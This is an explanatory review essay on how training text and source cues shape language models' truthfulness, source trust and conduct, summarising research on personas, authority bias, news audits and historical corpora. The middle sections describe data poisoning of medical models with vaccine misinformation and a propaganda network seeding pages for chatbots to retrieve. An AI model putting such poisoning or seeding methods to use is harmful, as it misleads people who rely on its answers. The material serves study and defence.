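| Address before the question | Easy school science | Hard school science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
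| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

As in the worked example, the prompt changes which answers a model gives without changing what it has learned. Each test had about 1,000 questions, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance, but the 7.3-point gap on common sense is too large for that. A trivia site also looks more like a quiz than a message board does, so the address may have influenced the kind of text the model wrote as well as its accuracy. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised the average across all ten tests, from 56.7 to 57.2 percent.

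### Truthfulness as a persona

Most documents in a corpus come without a web address, so a model would have to infer the source from the text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models sort writers into types. Writers who are usually right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call a group of writers who share such features a persona. A model that has learned the truthful persona could apply it to a subject even if it has seen only some of those writers discuss that subject.

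One experiment used Alpaca, an early model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca was trained further on four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 164. The questions cover separate subjects, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the weather.

Training Alpaca on true answers raised the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated truthful from 39 to 74 percent, and training it on false answers lowered the share to 10 percent. Human judges were stricter but saw the same pattern, with 32 percent before training, 58 percent after true answers and 7 percent after false ones. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. Training on a fifth of the question set produced nearly the full gain, which suggests that Alpaca already had many of the right answers and only needed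 to give them more often.

Part of the gain may come from the test. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right reply, so a model could score well by contradicting people. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that a truthful persona carries over to new material is therefore weaker than the evidence that an untruthful one does.

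Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial world where they could control who told the truth. Invented writers produced equations with made-up operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, which a truthful writer would use, and 1 under its false meaning. In one version of the world, some writers were right about nearly everything and others were wrong about nearly everything. In the other, each writer was right about some operators and wrong about the rest.

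A small model trained on the first world could predict how a truthful writer would use an operator that the writer had never used. When trained on the second world, it could not do this, and it gave false answers even for the most truthful writer. A persona can form only if the same people tend to be right about different things.

Newspapers and reference books might meet that condition, because an editor applies similar standards to every subject. Health advice may be an exception, since news sites did worse than average in Scullard and colleagues' study. A model that learned to trust news prose because it gets names and dates right could also trust it when it is wrong about vaccines.

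The artificial world also gave some evidence that a model can hold both the true and the false version of a claim. Whichever kind of writer the model was imitating, Joshi and colleagues could read the true answer from its internal numbers at least 92 percent of the time, and the false one at least 79 percent of the time, before it wrote its answer. Both figures were far higher than for unrelated answers. The model seems to have computed both answers and then picked the one that suited the writer. If larger models do the same, training them to be truthful may be fairly easy, because it only has to change which answer they pick.

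Joshi and colleagues mention another way a model could learn which writers are reliable. Its training text may include fact-checkers' verdicts on a few statements, which it could use to classify the rest as true or false. They didn't test this, but if it happens, fact-checkers' articles would influence how models treat many claims beyond the ones they cover.

### Small doses of misinformation

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues measured how much false text it takes to affect a model's medical answers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarizes the study. In one experiment, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, harmful content in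 the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

TechSpot reports that when false text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, more than 7 percent of the models' answers contained incorrect information. It also reports that models trained on the false text produced more harmful content on medical subjects the text didn't cover.

The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not distinguish the affected models from the others, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team worked. The researchers had more success with a program that worked like a fact-checking department, comparing the models' statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, which would also matter to a doctor using the program.

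The effect of misinformation on a given claim depends on its share of the text on that subject, so a dose of 0.001 percent of the whole corpus can matter. Suppose that text about a certain vaccine makes up 0.01 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 10 million tokens. Adding a 0.001 percent dose of misinformation about the vaccine, or 1 million tokens, would make it about 9 percent of everything the model reads on the subject. A model that merely followed frequencies would change its answers noticeably.

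Frequency explains the harm on other subjects less well, because the false text didn't change how often true or false claims about them appeared. Joshi and colleagues' account fits better. Alpaca became less truthful about one subject after training on false answers about another, and medical misinformation might similarly make a model more likely to write like an unreliable source whenever the subject is medicine.

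The doses Alber and colleagues used are a poor guide to how much harm ordinary unedited text does, because the text they added was deliberately false and concentrated on a few subjects. Careless writers' mistakes are scattered over millions of subjects and often contradict each other, and Krestnikov's results suggest that models handle such errors better.

### Frequency or inference

A model that recognizes edited prose also follows frequencies, but it tracks them separately for each kind of document. The disagreement is about how finely a model divides its training text and which cues it uses to do so.

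In Krestnikov's experiment with consistent false rules, the models had no preference for the truth when the two versions were equally common, and favored the false one when it was more common. This suggests that models follow frequency, but the experiment gave them no other clue, because both versions had the same style and came from no particular source. In the experiment with tags, the two versions were equally common and only the source distinguished them, and the model used it. Together these results suggest that models use information about sources when they have it and otherwise rely on frequency.

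Style is the clue a model is most likely to find in real text. Experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), cited by Krestnikov, found that models trained on conflicting information favor the version in more formal prose. This would often favor edited text, but it would favor a false claim in formal prose just as much. If a developer rewrote all 1,000 documents in the worked example to read like Wikipedia, the clue would be gone, and the probability of the right version would be 42.5 percent in every context.

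Model size may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The effect of the tags grew with model size, while the preference for the right answer over random errors stayed between about 54 and 57 percent in models from 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Leading models are far larger, and their developers also train them to give accurate answers, which could make them default to the truthful version whatever the prompt looks like.

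Released models seem to be influenced by both the source of a claim and its repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models prefer claims from newspapers and governments to claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from the less credible source can reverse this preference.

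## Tests of what finished models treat as reliable

Most tests of released models can't show whether a correct answer comes from pretraining, from later tuning in which developers reward accurate replies, or from a web page the model has just fetched. For example, a chatbot that correctly dates the candidacy of le Carré's father to 1950 may be drawing on any of the three. Its answer is evidence about the pretraining corpus only if it learned the year in pretraining.

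Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. A model without web access can't look anything up, and it can't have memorized facts that the researchers invented. Separating the effects of pretraining from those of tuning is harder, because it requires a copy of the model from before tuning, and the companies behind the leading chatbots seldom release one.

### Common misconceptions

Several of the training experiments used TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly.

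Those models had no web access, and most had little tuning, so the results come closer than most to isolating the effect of pretraining. But Lin and colleagues kept many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58 percent does not measure its performance on ordinary questions.

A high score means less today because the questions and answers have been online for five years and may be in the training text. Tuning on a few of them can also raise the score a great deal, as it did for Alpaca. *ConflictScore* (2026) pairs the questions with web documents that contradict each other and has the model choose between two answers, which tests how the model handles the documents as well as what it remembers.

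Misleading text in a prompt can also make a model fail on questions it otherwise answers reliably. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model and its training hadn't changed, so the prompt caused the whole drop.

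### Which pages persuade a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how models use pages they are given. They wrote disputed yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's help, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find paragraphs supporting each answer. The model read one paragraph from each side and was told to use nothing else. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported.

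They then edited the paragraphs to see what would raise the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered it. Adding a line at the top to state that the text was about the question raised it substantially. Suppose a magazine profile mentions the father's candidacy in passing, while a hurried blog post is titled "When did le Carré's father run for Parliament?" Based on these results, the blog post would probably win whether or not it gave the correct year.

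Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, so the models could not use a site's reputation. They also tested models that are now long outdated, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Even among these, GPT-4 was a partial exception, because its choices did not clearly depend on how similar a paragraph was to the question.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended this work to larger groups of pages, again without addresses. The dataset has 1,635 questions with about nine documents each. Four newer models read documents that opposed their initial answers. Independent documents changed the answer in 63 to 68 percent of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70 to 77 percent.

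Naphade concluded that repeating an argument can persuade a model more than independent support for it. But when a model changed its answer, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 independent documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Independent documents therefore seem to have worked faster. Paraphrases may have been more persuasive overall partly because they are easier to supply, as the average question had only four or five real documents on each side.

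Style mattered much more in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which tested agents that read many sources before reaching a conclusion. The researchers exposed the agents to misleading material in different formats and measured how often the agents adopted its false conclusion. The average was 61.0 percent for material that looked like a research paper, 53.0 percent for a blog, 44.0 percent for a news article and 37.5 percent for a post. The 23.5-point gap between papers and posts was wider than the 14.8-point gap between high-authority and low-authority sources.

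This may not contradict Wan and colleagues, since a web paragraph with added references still looks like a web paragraph. But blogs persuaded the agents more often than news articles did, which fits poorly with the idea that models favor text that looks edited.

### Ratings of news sites

For *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news sites. On a correlation scale where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated, the models agreed closely with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with human experts (0.50). Larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, while smaller ones made more mistakes. All nine leaned toward liberal American outlets in their default settings.

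A model that rates a site from its name alone must rely on its training, but it may not have inferred the site's reliability from the site's articles. It may have encountered the rating itself in pretraining, since Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online, or learned the site's reputation from what other people write about it.

Loru and colleagues examined how models arrive at such ratings in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). They compared six models' ratings with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They also had models and non-expert volunteers follow the same procedure of choosing criteria, fetching content and justifying a verdict. The models' verdicts were often close to the experts', but seemed to depend on associations between words. Loru and colleagues warn that models can mistake the form of a text for its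 reliability. Because the models fetched content when following the procedure, that part of the study doesn't isolate what they had learned in training.

### The same text under another name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of articles that had the same meaning but were labeled with different outlets, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that ignored the names would have chosen each outlet about half the time. The larger models had strong preferences, and they ranked the outlets in much the same order.

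Outlets' names also affected how the models chose among real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference.

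The design separates the effect of an outlet's name from that of its articles' content, but it can't show whether a model's preferences come from pretraining or tuning. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may rank outlets similarly because they were trained on much of the same web text. However, two models built on the same Llama base but tuned differently had markedly different preferences, so tuning must have contributed to those preferences.

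Khan and colleagues also looked for a direct link between the rankings and the training text by counting how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. The measure is crude because a sentence accusing an outlet of having no journalistic standards counts the same as one praising it.

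Schuster and colleagues went further and invented both the facts and the sources, which rules out memorized facts, known outlets and fetched pages. Each of their 13 models saw two tables that disagreed about, say, a fictional person's profession. They measured the effect of the sources as

SP = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives the answer in table A. If naming a newspaper as the source of table A and a private individual as the source of table B raises that probability from 50 to 60 percent, the newspaper has an advantage of 10 points.

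Eleven of the 13 models favored institutions over individuals. The newspapers had names such as "The Herald" with a fictional town added, so they had no track record, and a typical newspaper name was enough to produce this preference.

The models also responded to repeated text more than to the number of people who agreed. When two social media users contradicted a government agency in separate, identical tables, the models switched to the users' version, but they kept the agency's version when both users' names stood above a single table. Printing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect as printing identical tables from two users.

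Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with how the models had resolved conflicts between such sources. The models' stated preferences were the opposite of their actual choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. Ratings like those Yang and Menczer collected therefore do not reliably predict how a model will use a source.

### Wrong answers with an authoritative label

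*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond to a source with no name and no evidence. Eight models answered trivia questions, then saw a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. In seven of the models, the note changed between 45 and 88 percent of the answers that had been right. Notes that gave the source a more authoritative label changed more answers.

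The researchers also found a pattern in the open models' internal numbers that accompanied these endorsements. Adding the pattern could make a model abandon a correct answer even when the prompt mentioned no source. This links the behavior to a pattern inside the finished model but doesn't show whether that pattern came from pretraining or tuning.

Some of this deference could be reasonable. Developers tune models to use the material users supply, and a user who mentions a verified source presumably wants the model to give it weight. But the models had just answered these questions correctly, so the label often outweighed what they had learned about the subject.

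*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was much lower when a prompt attributed a wrong option to an expert than when a control prompt contained filler of similar length, so the extra words alone don't explain the drop. The researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of the source's identity. Their prompts had students "guess" an answer and other sources "choose" one, and the verb may also have mattered.

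### Audits with false news claims

Most of the publicity about chatbots and misinformation comes from audits by NewsGuard. The company collects false claims circulating in the news and asks chatbots about them. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard words each question in three ways. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the model's safeguards.

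NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites and data about false claims, including to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need such data. NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran its own test with NewsGuard's help for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR's staff judged the chatbots' answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

| Audit | Chatbots | False claims | Share of answers that failed |
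|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | news topics | 18% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | news topics | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10, on news topics | more than 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15, from Russia, China and Iran | about 25% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also cite a 2025 NewsGuard report that found false information in 28 percent of responses from 11 models. All of these figures cover claims that NewsGuard selected because they were false and spreading, and some of the questions were designed to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often models err in ordinary use.

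The apparent doubling between 2024 and 2025 may also exaggerate the change. Axios reports that in 2024 most chatbots declined to answer most questions about news and politics. If they had declined 30 of every 100 questions, the 18 false answers would be 26 percent of the 70 they answered, and the rise would be from 26 to 35 percent rather than from 18 to 35. In the 2025 audit, the rate of false answers ranged from 10 percent for Anthropic's Claude to 57 percent for Inflection's chatbot.

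The chatbots in NPR's test had web access, so the result reflects pretraining, tuning and search together. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so its count of failures includes muddled answers as well as plainly false ones. Even so, the first page of ordinary search results failed to challenge false claims more often than the chatbots did. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

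Two of the cases show how a source's name can help or harm an answer. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT responded that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video made to look like the magazine's work. Any model that gives weight to an outlet's name can be misled by material that falsely uses that name.

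### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of their answers. The network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that the network is "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots rather than trying to reach human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

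Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offered data voids as another explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds mostly bad pages. The researchers asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed.

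Differences in the questions and the scoring probably explain most of the large gap from NewsGuard's 33 percent. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and counted some answers toward the 33 percent even though they had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test was small and included only five of NewsGuard's prompts.

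Alyukov and colleagues' main evidence for data voids is the kind of question that led chatbots to cite the Pravda network. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The three broad questions, about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

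That inference is too strong, because a deliberate campaign could produce the same pattern. A propaganda network would have the most influence where it has the least competition, and it may even create data voids by inventing stories too obscure for anyone to rebut. Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate seeding as two problems that both occur. The results do suggest that the network has little influence on subjects that reliable outlets have covered.

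The audits also do not show whether any influence came through training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has just fetched it, so the page may not have been in its training text. Researchers could test for an effect of training by asking the same questions without web access and comparing models whose training text ends before the network began publishing each story with models whose training text ends after. One developer has filtered Russian state propaganda out of its model's training text without waiting for such evidence, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites NewsGuard's audit as one reason.

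If data voids are much of the problem, publishing reliable articles should help. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. But publishing such articles doesn't always work quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking outlet, asked several models about fake content and false claims, and got misinformation both before and after it published articles about that content and those claims.

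### Reputation, style and content

Reputation clearly affects models' choices, since changing the name on an article can change which article they pick. But models still favored a fictional *Herald*, which has no reputation, over a private individual. Some of what looks like knowledge of particular outlets may therefore be a response to names and formats that usually go with institutions. That is closer to judging by style, and an impostor can easily copy those names and formats.

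A claim's content seems to matter most when the model has learned a lot about the subject or can find a reliable page about it. Under those conditions, the chatbots NPR tested rejected most false stories. But a misleading passage or a "verified source" can override even a fact the model has learned. When a fact is obscure, such as the year a novelist's father stood for Parliament, the model may have little to judge it by except the source and the wording.

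The best sign that training text shapes such answers comes from comparing languages. NPR describes a study in *Nature* by researchers at the University of Oregon, Purdue University and elsewhere, who asked models about China's government and leaders. The answers were more favorable in Chinese than in English, and the pattern held for other countries with little press freedom. The researchers attribute this to governments' control over the media. State media can be a large part of a model's training text in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that they supply up to 17.8 percent of a language's web data, with the highest share in Uyghur.

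The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because tuning can also differ by language. A firmer test would start from a public corpus, such as the one used to train the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, which Schuster and colleagues included. Researchers could train one model on the full corpus, one without a newspaper's articles, and one without other people's statements about that newspaper. They could then attach the newspaper's name to invented facts and measure each model's preference for those facts before and after tuning, with web access off.

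The last two models would separate the effect of a newspaper's text from the effect of its reputation. A newspaper that blocks crawlers keeps its articles out of future corpora, but it can't remove the Wikipedia footnotes, blog posts and arguments that mention it. A model could therefore learn to favor the newspaper's name while training on very little text that the newspaper's editors had approved.

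## The standards of conduct and reasoning that text carries

Besides facts, a model learns from text how writers behave, such as whether they cite sources and how they respond when corrected. It learns this by predicting text, the same way it learns the year of an election. Suppose ten forum threads in a corpus contain a polite correction, and the next reply is an insult in eight of them and thanks in two. The model with the lowest loss gives the insult a probability of 80 percent, even though a fact-checker might find nothing wrong with any of the threads.

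### What editors taught and what they enforced

The case for edited text is that it contains many examples of good conduct. Newspapers attribute claims to named people, magazines print corrections, and a book's author has 300 pages to build an argument and answer objections. Editors also tend to cut abuse.

Some of the best conduct never gets into print, though. When an editor talks a writer out of a weak claim, readers see only the result. As Maier found, newspapers correct very few of their mistakes, so their archives contain few admissions of error. A forum thread preserves the whole argument, including the occasional user who changes their mind. A model might therefore learn more about conceding a point from a well-run forum than from a newspaper.

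The case against edited text is that editors also enforced the prejudices of their time. Mr. Gates rejected one story with the note "He's too Red". Editors decided whose opinions deserved space and whose English needed correcting. A filter trained partly on edited text favored student newspapers from richer and more urban areas.

Language models seem to have learned prejudice against some dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) repeated a series of American surveys on racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The researchers showed models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. The models judged speakers of African American English more negatively than people had in any of the surveys, including those of the 1930s. The models are now old, and the comparison does not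 show where the prejudice came from. Editors who kept the dialect out of print may have contributed, as may people who mocked it online.

### Prejudice in public-domain books and newspapers

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes often turn to old books and newspapers, most of which had a publisher or an editor. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly usable text, warns that models trained on such old material would reproduce its harmful language. In *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), Arnett, Jones and colleagues tried to measure and address the problem.

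Llama 3.1 scored two million samples from 13 sets of old texts in nine languages, rating each from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm: racial, sexual, religious and disability-based prejudice, and violence. A 1 meant the text implied a prejudice, and a 3 meant it openly promoted hatred or called for violence. Most samples scored 0 on all five. Violence was the most common problem, and for each of the other four, generally less than 5 percent of samples scored above 0.

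These rates are low, but as with the vaccine misinformation, the hostile share of the text about a group matters more than the share of all text. If 1 percent of old newspaper passages mention Jewish people and 40 percent of those are hostile to them, only 0.4 percent of all passages are antisemitic, but so are 40 percent of the passages about Jewish people that a model trains on. The scores also can't measure exclusion. If a newspaper never quoted a Black resident of its town, every article could still score 0.

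Ordinary toxicity filters work badly on this material because their developers trained them on web text. The one that Arnett and colleagues tested gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words do no better. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a female animal.

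Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on Llama's scores. It runs about 40 times faster than Llama and sorts texts by their total across the five categories:

- Texts with a total of up to 3 stay as they are, unless the whole 3 comes from one category.
- Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, get a content warning. Llama writes it and explains why the text may be harmful.
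- Texts with a total of 7 or more go back to Llama, which rewrites them without the prejudice and in a similar style.

These thresholds are lenient. An editorial that openly promotes hatred of one race but is otherwise inoffensive scores 3 and stays in the corpus with a warning. Arnett and colleagues wanted to preserve the historical text, and public-domain material is too scarce to discard freely. They also hoped the warnings would help a model reason about harmful ideas. They do not report testing a model trained on the treated text.

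### Models that have read only old print

Several groups have instead trained models only on old print, mostly to study the past without hindsight. The smallest English model in the table below is GPT-1914, from *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) presents the Polish model, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. The largest model is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

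| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 774 million | English books, 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | Polish periodicals and books, 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English text, 1700–1913, 98% from Harvard's library | 54 billion |
| talkie | 13 billion | English text from before 1931 | 260 billion |

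Scanning errors badly damage this text. Kocur tried to correct 20 sample passages by hand and found 45 percent too garbled to correct. In the legible ones, 0.68 percent of characters were wrong. Levine and colleagues compared models trained on scanned text with models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues avoided it because it tends to insert modern facts.

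All the same, talkie reproduces attitudes from its period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete sentences about 12 moral questions, including contraception, the death penalty and married women's paid work. The models gave opposing answers to ten. Talkie's completions described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and spanking a child as "justifiable", though its answers about spanking varied from one attempt to the next.

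Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, so the ten disagreements don't measure how far apart the models are on morality in general. Some of the difference may also come from OpenAI's heavy tuning of GPT-5.5 rather than from print. GPT-5.5's answers were noncommittal so often that the researchers had to restrict it to two choices. Levine and colleagues had already trained a twin of talkie on web text from FineWeb, with the same design and the same amount of computing. Asking that twin the 12 questions would separate the effect of the text from the effect of OpenAI's tuning.

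Talkie is also not a reliable guide to what most people thought. Its answers matched majority opinion in the oldest available polls on five of the eight questions from Gallup surveys. Those polls date from after 1930, so the mismatches could reflect changing opinion, but they could also reflect who got into print. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes the characters that talkie adopts, such as a physician, a journalist and a gentleman. These resemble the well-off, literate people who published in English at the time, and the essay points out that print excluded many women.

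The Polish models show how much the prompt matters. When Kocur prompted them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one version described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period. The largest version wrote what read like a careful demographic analysis, but it invented the numbers, putting 700,000 foreign Jews in a province with 82,000 Jews in total.

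Neutral prompts produced far less prejudice. Of 2,577 continuations by the largest version, 320 (12.4 percent) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2 percent of all the continuations were prejudiced, though the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3 percent. Using modern language models as judges would not settle the figure, because the highest prejudice rate obtained from five such models was 6.3 times the lowest.

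Old print can't show what editors contributed to these attitudes. Writers, editors and readers of 1900 shared many prejudices, and an unedited writer might have expressed them more crudely. A fair test would train one model on published text and another on private letters and diaries from the same years. Both models would still learn only from text that survived and that somebody chose to digitize, a limitation of archives that Göttlich, Loibner and Voth summarize in *History LLMs*.

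### Reasoning learned from books

The comparison between talkie, a model trained on old books and journals, and its web-trained twin gives no sign that edited text teaches better reasoning. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language and arithmetic, and worse on knowledge. Removing questions that a reader in 1930 couldn't have understood roughly halved the gap between the two models. Scanning errors probably held talkie back, so the comparison may be biased against printed text.

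The tests also favor the modern web. Luo and colleagues started with a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They kept about 5,400 questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. Qwen3-4B was still well ahead, but about half of its original lead had come from the style of the questions.

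Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, chose modern text for how well it explained ideas. They read 385 samples from each candidate source and gave a sample two points for explaining or supporting an idea well and one for clean formatting, and subtracted two for toxic content. The corpus of 57 billion tokens included research papers, philosophy, parliamentary debates and old books, but 40 percent was filtered web text. They excluded forums as ephemeral, and also excluded news, which is among the most heavily edited text on the web.

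Tan and Wang's model, with 1.57 billion parameters, scored 3.73 on a test in which GPT-4 grades a chatbot's answers out of ten. An Apple model trained on about 15 times as much text scored 3.34. This is only weak evidence that sustained explanation is good training text, because Tan and Wang also chose their later tuning data to do well on this test and did not train a matching model on less explanatory text. They also admit that they couldn't always verify the facts in their samples.

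### Filtering out toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. For some models, they used an automatic toxicity score to remove the most toxic documents. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognizing toxicity in other people's writing. The models that recognized it best were trained on text with the least toxic documents removed.

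A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for. A model that moderates a newspaper's comment section needs to recognize abuse, while a homework assistant mainly needs to avoid producing it. Recognizing abuse can also be part of good conduct, since a model that can't recognize an insult may repeat it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way around this choice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from the message board 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 percent of the text. The models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. The researchers then found the pattern in each model's internal numbers that accompanied toxic language, and pushed those numbers in the opposite direction while the model was writing.

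After this correction, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none. The best results came at about 10 percent 4chan text. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on plenty of abuse represents it more separately from everything else, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

The benefit appeared only after the correction, so the result doesn't show that a rude corpus makes a model polite by itself. The result may also be specific to toxicity, which is fairly easy to recognize from the wording. A model might have no equally clear pattern for sloppier standards, such as quoting a source out of context or ignoring an objection, and a developer would then have no clear pattern to target.

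### Tracing moral reasoning to its sources

Another approach is to search a trained model's training data for the text behind its moral judgments. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried this with OLMo-2-32B, an open model whose training text anyone can search. They collected 26,382 English answers in which the model explained its reasoning on moral questions, then searched the training data for documents containing the same strings of words. More than 90 percent of the documents they retrieved came from the DCLM web crawl.

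DCLM is a filtered crawl that includes edited sites as well as forums and blogs, so its large share of the matches does not show that the model learned its morals from unedited web pages. That share may also reflect DCLM's size. If a crawl supplies 95 percent of a corpus, and every document is equally likely to share a phrase with an answer, then 95 percent of the matches will come from the crawl even if it had no special influence on the model's judgments.

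Shared wording is poor evidence that a document influenced a model. Thousands of documents contain a phrase such as "it would be wrong to", and the model could have learned it from any of them. A story about someone who owns up to a mistake might also affect how a model behaves, even if the model's answers share no phrases with the story. Measuring a document's influence directly would require an ablation.

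Only about 3.1 percent of the words and word parts in the English answers were in passages that matched the training text, and the share was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from many sources instead of copying its moral judgments, though they say the matches don't establish cause. The low overlap is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show which sources the model generalized from.

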